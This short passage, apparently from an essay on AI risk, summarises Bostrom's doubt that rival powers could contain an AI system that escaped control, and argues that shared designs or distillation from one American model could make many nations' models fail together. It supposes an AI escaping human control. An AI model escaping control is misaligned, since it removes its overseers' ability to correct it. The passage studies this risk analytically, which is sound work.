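If there were several powers and one AI system escaped control, the others might at least help to contain it. Bostrom doubts that this would be reliable, since competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. He adds that if developers use the same designs, their systems may share faults. Distillation could have a similar effect. If several countries train their models on the outputs of one American model, those models may fail in the same way at the same time, even though the countries have separate governments and armies.
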